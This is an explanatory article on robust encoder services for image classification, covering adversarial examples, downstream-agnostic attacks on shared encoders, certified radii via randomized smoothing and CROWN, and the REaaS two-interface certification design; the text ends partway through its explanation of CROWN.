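# Robust encoders as a service: building adversarially robust classifiers on a shared pre-trained encoder

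## What is an encoder service, and what would make it robust?

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph, into a feature vector, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred. All later computation uses this list instead of the photograph. Similar photographs produce similar lists. Training a good encoder takes a great deal of data and computing power, so most organisations that need one get it from a provider. They then add their own small classifier, called the head, which turns the feature vector into a label. In an encoder service, one provider supplies an encoder to many clients in this way.

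Classifiers built this way share a well-known weakness of neural networks. An attacker can make them misclassify an input by changing it slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. The idea of a robust encoder service is that the provider, who trains the encoder once, should deal with as much of this problem as possible for every client. *REaaS* (Qu, Jia and Gong, 2023), short for "robust encoder as a service", gave the idea its name and cited OpenAI's GPT-3 interface and Clarifai's General Embedding model as existing encoder services.

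### From a photograph to a label

The conference slides for *REaaS*, by Qu, Jia and Gong, use the example of a company that makes traffic-sign readers for cars. The company has photographs of signs with labels such as "stop", "yield" and "20 mi/h". It runs each photograph through the provider's encoder, collects the feature vectors, and trains a head to map vectors to labels. In the finished product, the encoder turns a picture of a new sign into a vector, and the head maps that vector to a label such as "stop". If x is the input, f the encoder and g the head, the label is g(f(x)).

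The head can be very small. Qu and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each and trained it for 25 passes over the client's data. Nearly everything the product can do with images comes from the encoder f, which the client did not make.

The provider also may not have designed f to resist attacks. Many encoders are trained by self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. The provider crops, flips and recolours each picture at random, then trains the network to give similar vectors to two versions of the same picture and dissimilar vectors to versions of different pictures. This teaches the network to tolerate random changes, but nothing in the training objective keeps the vector stable when an attacker searches for the most damaging change to a picture.

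### Three forms of supply

A client's options for improving robustness depend on whether the provider offers the encoder through an interface that returns only feature vectors, as weights that the client leaves frozen, or as weights that the client retrains.

With a feature interface, the client sends an image over the network and receives a vector. It never sees the weights, the numbers inside the encoder that are set by training. The client can train its head however it likes and choose what to send, including many noisy copies of one image, but each copy is another query that uses resources on both sides. It cannot use any method that has to follow a signal through the encoder layer by layer.

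With frozen weights, the client runs its own copy of the encoder and changes only the head. It can inspect every layer, test its system by attacking it, and run noisy copies of an input through the encoder, paying only for the computation. Some clients leave the encoder unchanged to save money. Others have little choice because a larger system depends on it. *Dithering Defense* (2026) gives the example of PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images and contains a frozen encoder, SigLIP. Applying adversarial training (training on inputs perturbed to cause the largest loss) to SigLIP would require retraining all of PaliGemma.

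With retrained weights, the client continues training the encoder on its own data. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps them fixed and trains small additional matrices, which takes less compute. With either method, the client can now improve the encoder's resistance to attack, but can also destroy any resistance the provider built in. A guarantee computed for the provider's weights does not apply to the client's new ones.

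How the encoder is supplied also determines what an attacker has access to. If clients can download the weights, usually everyone else can too, and an attacker can take their time developing an attack on an exact copy. With a feature interface, the attacker doesn't get that copy but can still practice on a similar public encoder.

### Adversarial examples and their size

An adversarial example is an input x + δ, where δ is a small perturbation and g(f(x + δ)) differs from the label the classifier correctly gave x. In Qu and colleagues' slides, adding a little carefully chosen noise to a picture of a stop sign changes one entry of the feature vector from 0.3 to 0.1, and the head classifies the sign as "60 mi/h".

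A classifier can withstand ordinary image damage and still fail under a deliberate attack. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) tested a classifier built on DINOv2, a widely used public encoder. It was right on 96.3% of clean images, 94.5% after heavy blurring and 95.8% after strong JPEG compression. It was right on none after a deliberate perturbation much fainter than the blurring.

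Two definitions of "small" are in common use. The ℓ2 size of δ is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any one pixel value. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, so papers write ℓ∞ sizes as fractions such as 10/255. The two sizes can differ greatly for the same perturbation. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and changing each of them by 10/255 gives an ℓ∞ size of about 0.04 but an ℓ2 size of about 2.2. A guarantee against all perturbations up to ℓ2 size R covers all perturbations up to an ℓ∞ size of only R divided by the square root of the number of values, or about R/55 for this image.

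Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under particular attacks, so a better attack could lower it. Certified accuracy at a given size is the share it labels correctly with a proof that no perturbation smaller than that size can change the label. For one classifier and one size, the true worst-case accuracy lies between the certified and robust accuracies, and the gap can be wide.

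### What a certificate guarantees

Certified accuracy relies on proving a certified radius for each input. A classifier h has certified radius R at an input x if h(x + δ) = h(x) for every δ with ℓ2 size below R. The mean radius over a test set, called the average certified radius (ACR), summarizes these radii in one number. If misclassified inputs count as zero, the ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against perturbation size.

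The definition starts from the original image x, but because distance is the same in both directions, it also helps a client that cannot tell whether an attacker has already altered the image it receives. Suppose a car's camera image arrives as x′, and the client computes a radius of 0.64 around x′. If an attacker made x′ by moving some original x less than 0.64, then x lies within 0.64 of x′. Every image within that radius receives the same label as x′, so x does too, and the attack has not changed the label.

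This argument has limits. The classifier may already have been wrong about x. The certificate also rules out only attacks within the radius. An attacker who moved the image further may have placed it well inside the "60 mi/h" region, where the client can compute a valid radius around the wrong label without detecting the attack.

### Two ways to compute a radius

Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier with a vote. Let F be any classifier, for instance the encoder and head together. The client makes N copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of each copy, runs F on all of them, and returns the most frequent label. This voting procedure is a new classifier, the smoothed classifier, and the certificate belongs to it and not to F. From the vote count a standard statistical method gives p, a lower confidence bound on how often the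 winning label would appear if the voting went on for ever. The certified radius is then

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a share into a number of standard deviations: Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. Qu and colleagues take the result from a 2019 paper by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter.

This works because moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change much, however erratic F is. In the worst case, the winning label's share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 size of δ. The label keeps its majority until ‖δ‖ reaches σΦ⁻¹(p), where this worst-case share is exactly one half.

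With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, about 0.64. On a 32 × 32 colour image, that covers a change of just under 3/255 to every pixel value. If p is one half or less, there is no certificate. More noise raises the radius for a given p, but it also obscures the sign, which tends to lower p.

The number of copies also matters, because a small sample cannot support a high p. With an error probability of 0.001, if all of 100 copies agree, p is about 0.93 and the radius about 0.75. If all of 100,000 agree, the radius is about 1.9. Qu and colleagues used 100,000 copies in their main experiments, which through a plain feature interface means 100,000 queries to certify one photograph. A client can avoid this by adding the noise to the feature vector instead, so that only the head has to run repeatedly. The resulting radius limits how far the feature vector may move, but does not yet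 limit changes to the pixels. Converting it to a pixel radius requires a bound on feature displacement, which is how far a perturbation of a given size can move the vector. A client without the weights needs the provider's help to get this bound, for example through a second interface.

The deterministic alternative is bound propagation. It starts from all perturbations up to size r and computes limits on each layer's output from the limits on the previous layer, ending with the label scores. CROWN, the version that Qu and colleagues use, bounds each score above and below by linear functions of the input. If the lowest possible score of the predicted label exceeds the highest possible score of every other label, no perturbation smaller than r can change the result. The certified radius is the largest r for which this holds. The certificate requires no sampling, has no error probability, and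 applies to the classifier itself instead of a smoothed version of it. But the method needs the weights of everything it certifies, and it often yields smaller radii than smoothing does.

### Why sharing an encoder matters

Everything said so far about the traffic-sign company applies to any user of neural networks. Sharing an encoder adds another problem. *Big Security Issues of Big Foundation Models* (Gong, 2023) calls it a "single point of failure" because a flaw in the encoder is a flaw in every product built on it. Adversarial examples pose this problem only if an attacker can exploit the encoder without knowing what the clients use it for.

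*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is possible with an attack called AdvEncoder. The attack assumes that the attacker has bought or downloaded the encoder but knows neither the provider's training data nor the clients' tasks. Using an unrelated collection of images, without labels, the attacker computes one fixed perturbation and adds it to every image. A head classifies images by where their feature vectors lie, so a perturbation that moves the vectors far from their usual places is likely to make any head misclassify the image.

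Zhou and colleagues tested encoders from fourteen self-supervised methods, trained on either CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) or the much larger ImageNet. The downstream tasks used those two datasets, STL-10 (pictures of objects) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). With the perturbation limited to 10/255, the attack's success rates ranged from 30% to 97% over 224 combinations. On traffic signs, with CIFAR-10 as the attacker's own data, they ranged from 64% to 93% depending on the encoder. Some encoders held up fairly well on STL-10. A success rate near 90% on a balanced ten-class task may mean the classifier has failed completely, because giving every image the same label would get 90% of them wrong.

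A success rate does not show how accurate the classifier was before the attack. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, ran AdvEncoder again at the same 10/255 limit and measured accuracy before and after the attack. The table gives their averages over eleven kinds of undefended encoder.

| Client's task | CIFAR-10 encoders: clean | CIFAR-10 encoders: attacked | ImageNet encoders: clean | ImageNet encoders: attacked |
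|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 79.2% | 17.2% | 70.1% | 14.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 66.4% | 13.1% | 65.2% | 12.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 22.4% | 69.7% | 14.9% |
| STL-10 | 82.6% | 52.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% |
| Animals | 88.5% | 54.2% | 66.0% | 43.0% |
| ImageNet, 20 classes | 63.1% | 33.2% | 50.5% | 23.5% |

The damage varies widely, and it is not obvious why it is so much smaller for animals than for signs. For the company in the example, though, the result is bad with either set of encoders.

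These encoders are small by current standards, and a single fixed perturbation is a crude attack. Pulfer and colleagues let the attacker compute a new perturbation for each image, still without using the head, and applied the attack to DINOv2. Classification accuracy fell from 96.3% to 0.1%, although the typical change to a pixel value was only about 2.5/255. The same altered images also lowered the score of a second head, which outlines objects, from 81.4 to 11.6. An attack designed for the outlining head alone lowered that score slightly further but left classification accuracy at 40.6%. So attacking the encoder without knowing the client's task was almost as effective as targeting that task, and it also worked against a second task.

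Hiding an encoder's weights behind an interface gives limited protection, because attacks made on public encoders can also work on a hidden one. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) made a single perturbation of size 12/255 using up to 64 public CLIP encoders, which are trained on images with their captions, and then tested it on nine others. The classifiers had no trained head and instead compared the image's vector with vectors for written descriptions of the classes. Accuracy on traffic signs lost 89.4% of its clean value, and the average loss over eight datasets was 75.6%. When the perturbation was made using only one encoder, the average loss was 48.4%. Pulfer and colleagues, who also used one encoder at a time, found that their attacks seldom worked on a different model. Secrecy presumably protects an unusual encoder better than one that resembles many public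 ones.

An attacker can also choose which error the classifier makes. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) perturbed images so that their vectors resembled that of one picture chosen in advance. The client's head tends to give the altered images the same label as that picture, so the attacker doesn't need to know the client's list of labels. The share of altered images given that label, averaged over ten encoder types, ranged from 61% to 100% across nine pairings of attacker's data and client's data. On a CLIP encoder, it ranged from 68% to 100%. A stop sign misread as "60 mi/h" could be more dangerous than one misread at random, though the study did not include traffic signs.

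The studies disagree on whether retraining the encoder protects a client from attacks prepared on the original weights. Pulfer and colleagues prepared attacks on the public DINOv2 weights and applied them to adapted versions of the model. Accuracy under attack was 0.2% with frozen weights, 10.4% after LoRA and 92.4% after full fine-tuning, and two other encoders showed the same pattern. But Zhou and colleagues found that their AdvEncoder attack still worked well after full fine-tuning. In a study of targeted attacks by Lei and colleagues, the rate at which the attack forced its chosen label averaged 84% to 100% for each of six fine-tuned encoders.

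The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning changed the weights by different amounts in the two studies. Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet, which has over a million images. The targeted study used STL-10, which has 5,000 labelled training images, and attributes the attack's survival to the encoder barely changing. The attacks also differed, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, a client with a few thousand photographs of signs should not rely on fine-tuning to protect its encoder from an attacker.

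## When does a robust encoder make the classifier on top of it robust?

The head receives only the feature vector, so a perturbation can change the label only by moving that vector across one of the head's decision boundaries. The label cannot change if the vector moves less than its margin, the distance to the nearest boundary. Every design for a robust encoder service relies on this fact. The provider limits how far a perturbation can move the vector, and the client trains a head that leaves a wide margin.

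### The condition for a linear head

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, worked out when a robust encoder makes a linear head on top of it robust. A linear head has a row of weights Wᵢ for each label i. It multiplies Wᵢ by the feature vector f(x), entry by entry, and adds up the results to get the label's score, or logit, sᵢ = Wᵢ · f(x). The classifier predicts the label with the highest logit.

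Suppose the winner is y. For another label j to overtake it, the perturbation has to close the gap s_y − s_j. The perturbation changes that gap by

(W_y − W_j) · (f(x + δ) − f(x)).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The gap therefore shrinks by at most ‖W_y − W_j‖ times the displacement, and y keeps its lead over every other label if

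‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ < min over j ≠ y of (s_y − s_j) / ‖W_y − W_j‖

for every allowed δ. This is the second of the two theorems in the paper. The right-hand side is the margin.

Suppose the traffic-sign head gives a photograph a logit of 2.0 for "stop" and 0.8 for "yield", and the difference between the two weight rows has length 1.5. The logit gap is 1.2, so the prediction can't change from "stop" to "yield" if the encoder keeps the displacement below 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8. The client has to repeat the calculation for every other label, because the runner-up isn't always the label that the smallest displacement could reach. If "20 mi/h" has a logit of only 0.5 but its row differs from the "stop" row by a vector of length 2.5, the allowed displacement is 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6, and this smaller figure is the margin.

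Making the head more confident does not widen its margin. Doubling all its weights doubles the gap to 2.4, but it also doubles the row difference to 3.0, so the allowed displacement is still 0.8. The provider can similarly reduce displacement without improving robustness. If it divides every feature vector by ten, displacement falls tenfold, but so does the margin of a head that multiplies its weights by ten to compensate. Nguyen, Lim and Torr (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning*, warn that an encoder trained to minimise raw distance can "cheat" in this way. A displacement of 0.5 therefore means little unless we know how far apart the encoder puts different images.

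The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it covers the worst case, in which the perturbation moves the feature vector straight toward the nearest boundary. A feature vector has hundreds of entries, and the perturbation that moves it furthest may move it mostly parallel to the boundary. The label then stays the same even though the displacement exceeds the margin.

### A bound that needs no task

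The other theorem concerns loss, the penalty used in training, which rises as the head gives less probability to the correct label. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it reads

adversarial loss − clean loss ≤ 2 × (length of the longest weight row) × (mean displacement) + sampling error.

If a perturbation moves the vector by a distance D, the logit of label i changes by at most ‖Wᵢ‖ × D, again by Cauchy–Schwarz. Cross-entropy changes by at most twice the largest change in any logit. Averaging over images gives the bound. The sampling error covers the difference between the images tested and the population they came from. With 10,000 images not used in training and 95% confidence, it is about 1.4% of the largest possible loss. For other losses, including some for predicting numbers instead of labels, the factor of 2 changes, and sometimes the measure of weight size changes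 too.

The mean displacement in this bound does not depend on the head, the labels or the task. Nern and colleagues call it the adversarial sensitivity score. To compute it, a provider takes a set of unlabelled images, searches for the perturbation of each that moves its feature vector furthest, and averages the distances. A provider could compute the score before it has any clients, and a client with the weights could compute it before labelling any images. However, the search is an ordinary attack, with 20 steps in these experiments, and may not find the largest possible displacement, so the score may be too low and is not a guarantee.

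The bound also gives a reason to keep the head's weights small. When Nern and colleagues penalised large weights while training a head for CIFAR-10, the longest row of weights shrank from 4.4 to 2.1 and the rise in loss under attack fell from 0.74 to 0.46. However, halving every weight halves the bound without moving the decision boundaries, so every attack that changed a label before still changes it. A weight penalty does more than rescale the head and may well widen the margins too, but the smaller rise in loss doesn't prove that it did.

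### Tests on two robust encoders

Nern and colleagues tested both theorems on two public encoders, one adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and the other on ImageNet. They froze each encoder and trained linear heads for CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and Intel Image (photographs of scenes such as forests and streets). The ℓ∞ attack size was 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder and 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder, so we can't tell which encoder is better by comparing the two halves of the table.

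| Encoder trained on | Client's task | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Images meeting the condition | Sensitivity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% | 1.05 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% | 15.7 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87% | 0% | 0% | 53.2 |
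| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% | 2.75 |

Every image that met the condition kept its label under attack. Given the proof, a label could have changed only if the attack had badly underestimated the displacement, so this result mainly tests the attack.

Few images met the condition, which is the more informative finding. In the first row, at least two thirds of the images that withstood the attack did not meet the condition. Some of these are probably safe because, as explained above, the worst displacement points in a harmless direction. A better attack might succeed on others, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two groups.

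The loss bound is even looser. For the CIFAR-100 encoder and the CIFAR-10 task, it allows the loss to rise by 2 × 4.4 × 0.98, or about 8.6, but the measured rise was 0.74. Across the six pairs in the table, the bound was about 12 to 55 times the measured rise. It includes the factors that matter, but it is too loose to forecast a loss.

### Robust on which images?

The ImageNet encoder's results on CIFAR-10 are the most worrying for a client. Although the encoder was adversarially trained and the head reached 92% clean accuracy, an attack of 1/255 left only 16% of images correctly classified. On Fashion-MNIST, the same attack left none correctly classified. The same encoder did very well on Intel Image, at 85.3%.

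The sensitivity score separates these cases without using labels. The encoder scored 1.27 on ImageNet's own pictures, 2.75 on Intel Image, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST. Adversarial training had kept the feature vectors steady around pictures like those it used, and the enlarged thumbnails from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST are not like those pictures. Robustness in this sense is a property of an encoder and a distribution of images together, so a provider's robustness figures for its own test set are a poor guide to how robust the encoder will be on the traffic-sign company's photographs of signs taken from a moving car.

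Part of the damage may come from enlarging the images. Nern and colleagues had enlarged the CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 256 × 256 pixels, and they repeated the test with less enlargement. At 128 × 128, clean accuracy fell from 92% to 86% but robust accuracy rose from 16% to 57%. At 64 × 64, clean accuracy was 64% and robust accuracy was 48%. A larger image gives an attacker more pixel values to change, which could account for some of the damage. It can't account for all of it, because the encoder is stable on ImageNet's images, which are just as large, and because even at 64 × 64 the score was 8.2.

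In a second experiment, Nern and colleagues changed the images more gradually. They added noise or blur to the CIFAR-100 images and trained a new head on the CIFAR-100 encoder for each altered version. With the heaviest blur, clean accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.9%, robust accuracy fell from 46.8% to 35.5%, and the score rose from 0.84 to 1.20. Noise had a similar but smaller effect. So a modest shift in the data removes some robustness, and a large one can remove all of it.

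A large increase in the score is a good reason not to trust a frozen encoder on a new task, but small differences are harder to interpret. The CIFAR-100 encoder's score was twice as high on Fashion-MNIST as on CIFAR-10, yet its robust accuracy was also higher, presumably because clothes are easier to tell apart and the head's margins were wider. In the resizing test, robust accuracy more than tripled while the score fell only from 15.7 to 12.7. A client that fine-tunes the encoder has to recompute the score.

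Comparing scores between encoders is worse, because their feature spaces can differ in scale. Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, avoid this problem by measuring the share of pairs of unrelated images that lie closer together in feature space than an image and its perturbed copy. For MOCOv2, a self-supervised encoder with no adversarial training, the median share was 99.9% under an ℓ∞ attack of 0.05, or about 13/255. Further training on perturbed inputs reduced this to 3.4%.

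Even without the problem of scale, one number isn't enough to describe an encoder's robustness. Petrov and Kwiatkowska also measured breakaway risk, which is how often a perturbed image ends up closer to some other random image than to its own original. A further measure, overlap risk, uses pairs of images. An attacker perturbs each image to pull it towards the other, and overlap risk is the chance that the perturbed second image ends up closer to the first image's original vector than the perturbed first image does. Among the self-supervised encoders without adversarial training, AMDIM had the lowest overlap risk and the highest breakaway risk, so a provider who advertised only one of these measures could make it look like the best or the worst of the group.

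### The encoder also limits the margin

A head can only leave wide margins if the encoder puts images with different labels far apart, so margin depends partly on the provider. The division of labour described at the start, which made the provider responsible for displacement and the client for margin, is therefore too simple.

*CANDOR* (2026), a study of frozen encoders for medical images, states this limit precisely. Suppose a head's score changes by at most L per unit of distance in feature space, and two images with opposite labels are a distance D apart in that space. If the head classifies both correctly with a score margin of at least m, then m/L is at most D/2, because the score must change by at least 2m over the distance D. For feature vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95, D is about 0.32, so m/L is at most 0.16. Training the head differently cannot raise this limit,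 but a client could switch to other features or combine several encoders.

A provider that minimizes only displacement can therefore make the encoder worse. An encoder that maps every image to the same vector has zero displacement and is useless. Nguyen and colleagues describe a milder version. Suppose two images from different classes are less than 2ε apart, where ε is the allowed perturbation size. The image halfway between them is then an allowed perturbation of both. If the encoder gives every image the same vector as all of its allowed perturbations, both originals get the halfway image's vector, and no head can classify both correctly.

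An experiment on speech encoders shows how much this matters. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, trained encoders on unlabelled speech to reduce displacement. A second term in the training objective kept the vectors of clean recordings close to their original values. On the Wav2Vec2 encoder, displacement fell by 81.8% and robust accuracy rose by 43.8 percentage points, averaged over four tasks. Without the second term, displacement fell by 93.2%, but robust accuracy rose by only 13.5 points and clean accuracy fell by 20.8 points.

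Unlike the traffic-sign company, each of their clients builds its features from a weighted mixture of all the encoder's layers, choosing the weights for its own task. Since the weights are positive and add up to one, the mixture cannot move further than the layer that moves most. The provider should therefore steady that layer, whichever mixture a client later chooses. Steadying only the last layer gained 22.6 points, about half as much.

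Mousavi and colleagues then tested how much a client could improve robustness by retraining only the linear head. They froze the encoder and the mixture, and trained the head on clean recordings to increase its margins directly. Averaged over three encoders and four tasks, this raised robust accuracy by 4.0 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points. The gain is small next to the 46.4 points from the encoder, but it takes little computation and no adversarial examples. All these figures are for attacks with an ℓ2 norm of at most about 3% of the recording's.

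### Heads that are not linear

Nern and colleagues' theorems do not cover the head in Qu and colleagues' experiments, which has two hidden layers. The underlying argument still applies, but the margin is harder to find. One way to find it is to use a limit L on how fast the gap between two logits can change, as in *CANDOR*. The label is then safe if the displacement is less than the gap divided by L. The product of the spectral norms of the head's layers limits how fast the logit vector can change. The gap between two logits can change up to √2 times as fast, so L is √2 times that product, which is usually a loose limit. Another way is to certify the head on feature vectors, by smoothing or bound propagation, and use the certified radius as the margin.

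The loss bound extends more easily. In *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove a version for any head whose loss changes at a limited rate as the feature vector moves. They measure the encoder by its adversarial contrastive loss, which is low when a perturbed image's vector stays close to the original's and away from other images' vectors.

The bound from Nguyen and colleagues requires even less of the head. Their encoder maps each image to a narrow Gaussian distribution over feature vectors instead of a single vector. They measure how far a perturbation moves this distribution by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If no single loss can exceed M, and K is the mean over images of the largest divergence a perturbation can cause, the loss under attack exceeds the clean training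 loss by at most (M/√2) × √K. With M = 3 and K = 0.02, that is 0.3. Rescaling the feature vectors leaves the divergence unchanged, so the encoder can't lower it by shrinking them. However, the client must use a head that never gives any label a probability near zero, because otherwise M has no limit.

### Learning robustness from many tasks

These results concern how much a given encoder's stability contributes to the robustness of the classifier on top of it. Separate theoretical work examines whether training an encoder on some tasks can make it robust on others.

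Zou and Liu (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, give a bound for encoders trained on unlabelled images. They assume that all images come from a fixed set of hidden classes, and that a client's task is to tell two of these classes apart. Averaged over such tasks, the adversarial loss is at most

(R − τℓ₀) / (1 − τ) + sampling error,

where R is the encoder's own adversarial contrastive loss in pre-training, τ is the chance that two randomly drawn classes are the same, and ℓ₀ is the loss when the two classes get equal scores. With ten equally common classes τ is 0.1, so little is lost in the conversion. The bound holds even for a very simple head whose weight rows are the average clean feature vectors of each class, so the client needs no adversarial training. But it is an average over tasks, and a particular client may do much worse.

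With labelled tasks, the gain comes from pooling data. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, showed for linear encoders that adversarial training on several source tasks can give a better shared encoder than standard training, because it concentrates on the tasks that are easiest to classify. Watkins, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning*, extended the theory to deep encoders. In their setting the provider has t tasks with n labelled examples each, and the client has m examples. The client's adversarial loss exceeds the best achievable by an amount that shrinks roughly as

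√( d·C_g/n + d·C_f/(nt) + k·C_g/m ),

where d is the number of input values, k is the length of the feature vector, and C_f and C_g measure the complexity of the encoder and the head. The encoder is by far the more complex of the two, and its term is divided by nt, the whole of the provider's data. The client's own examples only have to pay for the head.

This formula is the economic case for a robust encoder service, but it depends on three conditions. The client must train its head on adversarial examples, which is difficult through an interface that returns only feature vectors. The provider's tasks must be diverse enough to cover what the client's task needs. All tasks, including the client's, must also draw their inputs from the same distribution, which Nguyen and colleagues assume too. Neither theory therefore covers the ImageNet encoder's failure on CIFAR-10, and neither would cover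 many real clients.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves a stronger result in a simpler setting, with no separate head. The client gives a fixed, simplified transformer some clean labelled examples followed by a new input, and the model predicts the input's label. The paper proves that, as the number of examples grows, a single adversarially pre-trained model with enough layers approaches the lowest robust error any classifier could achieve on each new task. A model with standard pre-training does not, even with unlimited tasks and examples.

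The reason is that adversarial training puts much less weight on input directions that a small perturbation can cancel. In the simplest case, each input direction i has a mean μᵢ that points towards the correct label and a variance vᵢ. The best ordinary classifier gives that direction a weight of μᵢ/vᵢ, and the best robust one gives it μᵢ/(vᵢ + c), where c grows with the attack size. Suppose one direction has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. The ordinary weights are 1 and 10, so the two directions count equally on a typical clean input. But a perturbation of 0.1 cancels the second direction's average signal, while cancelling the first takes a perturbation of 1. For an attack of ℓ2 size 0.35, c is 0.5 and the weights become 0.67 and 0.20. Clean examples alone do not show that the second direction is dangerous, but the encoder learns this from adversarial pre-training.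 The lesson applies to every new task because the tasks in Kumano's model are all rotations of a single pair of Gaussian clouds, with the same means and variances.

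## How can a client certify its classifier without seeing the encoder?

A client with only a feature interface can compute its head's margin but not the limit on feature displacement, because that depends on encoder weights it never sees. Qu and colleagues designed REaaS so that the provider computes this limit on request, through a second interface.

### Three obstacles in an ordinary service

If the provider returns only feature vectors, the traffic-sign company cannot compute certified radii by using bound propagation on the whole classifier, because that requires the encoder's weights.

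A client can use randomized smoothing, but it must send the encoder a separate query for every noisy copy of a photograph, in both training and certification. A head does better on noisy photographs if it has trained on them, and the usual recipe draws fresh noise in every pass over the data, so 25 passes take 25 queries per training photograph. A company with 10,000 training photographs would send 250,000 queries for training. Certifying 1,000 photographs with 100,000 noisy copies each would take another 100 million.

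The company could train the head without noise or use fewer copies of each test image, but its certified radii would shrink. Qu and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with an encoder pre-trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes. The full procedure gave an average certified radius (ACR) of 0.157. Training the head without noise lowered it to 0.106. Using 1,000 copies per test image instead of 100,000 lowered it to 0.132, and using 100 lowered it to 0.091.

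The third obstacle is that the client cannot train the encoder. Smoothing certifies a large radius only when the classifier still recognises the sign under heavy noise, and this encoder was not trained to handle such noise. The client can train its head on the feature vectors of noisy photographs, but the head can't recover details the encoder has lost. A denoising network in front of the encoder might help, and would cut the training queries to one per photograph, but Qu and colleagues doubt that a client with little data could train such a network.

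### Two interfaces and three steps

REaaS keeps the ordinary feature interface and adds one that Qu and colleagues call the F2IPerturb-API, for "feature to input". To train its head, the client queries the feature interface once for each training photograph and stores the vectors. If it plans to use smoothing, it adds fresh noise to the stored vectors in each pass, which takes no further queries. It then certifies a new photograph x in three steps:

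1. The client sends x to the feature interface and receives the feature vector f(x).
2. It certifies its head g alone, treating f(x) as the input. This gives a feature-space radius R_F: the head's label stays the same as long as the vector moves by less than R_F.
3. It sends x and R_F to the second interface, which returns a radius R in pixel space.

The client can choose its method for the second step. It can run bound propagation on the head, whose weights it has, or smooth the head by adding noise to the feature vector and counting votes. Smoothing still takes 100,000 runs, but only of a small network on the client's own machine. With smoothing, the radius protects the smoothed head's label, and the final certificate includes smoothing's small probability of error. The provider's part adds no further chance of error because it involves no sampling.

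The third step is valid if every perturbation smaller than R moves the feature vector by less than R_F. The provider therefore wants the largest radius with that property:

R = max r, such that ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ < R_F for every δ with ‖δ‖ < r.

Finding the largest displacement exactly is impractical for a deep encoder, because the displacement is a complicated function of δ with many local peaks. An attack could miss the maximum, so the provider needs an upper bound, even if it overestimates the true value. Qu and colleagues compute one with CROWN.

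### How CROWN limits a single feature

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN for whole classifiers. The method works equally well on any output of a network, including one entry of a feature vector.

Most operations in such a network are linear. The exception is the activation function, commonly ReLU, which outputs a neuron's input z if it is positive and zero otherwise. If no perturbation could change the sign of any neuron's input, the network would act as one linear function a · x + b around the photograph. Its largest value under perturbations of size r would then be its value at the photograph plus r times the length of a.

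The difficulty comes from neurons whose input can be negative or positive, depending on the perturbation. CROWN encloses each of them between two straight lines. If z can range from l (below zero) to u (above zero), ReLU never rises above the line

u(z − l)/(u − l),

which joins its values at the two ends of the range. It also never falls below the line az, for any slope a from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues choose a = 1 when u is at least as large as −l, and a = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU curve.

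CROWN then works backwards from the output. A feature is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. To get an upper limit, CROWN replaces each output by its upper line where its weight is positive and by its lower line where its weight is negative. This gives a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, and CROWN repeats the replacement layer by layer until it has a linear function of the pixels. The limit over all perturbations of size r then follows from the formula for linear functions. Swapping the upper and lower lines gives the lower limit.

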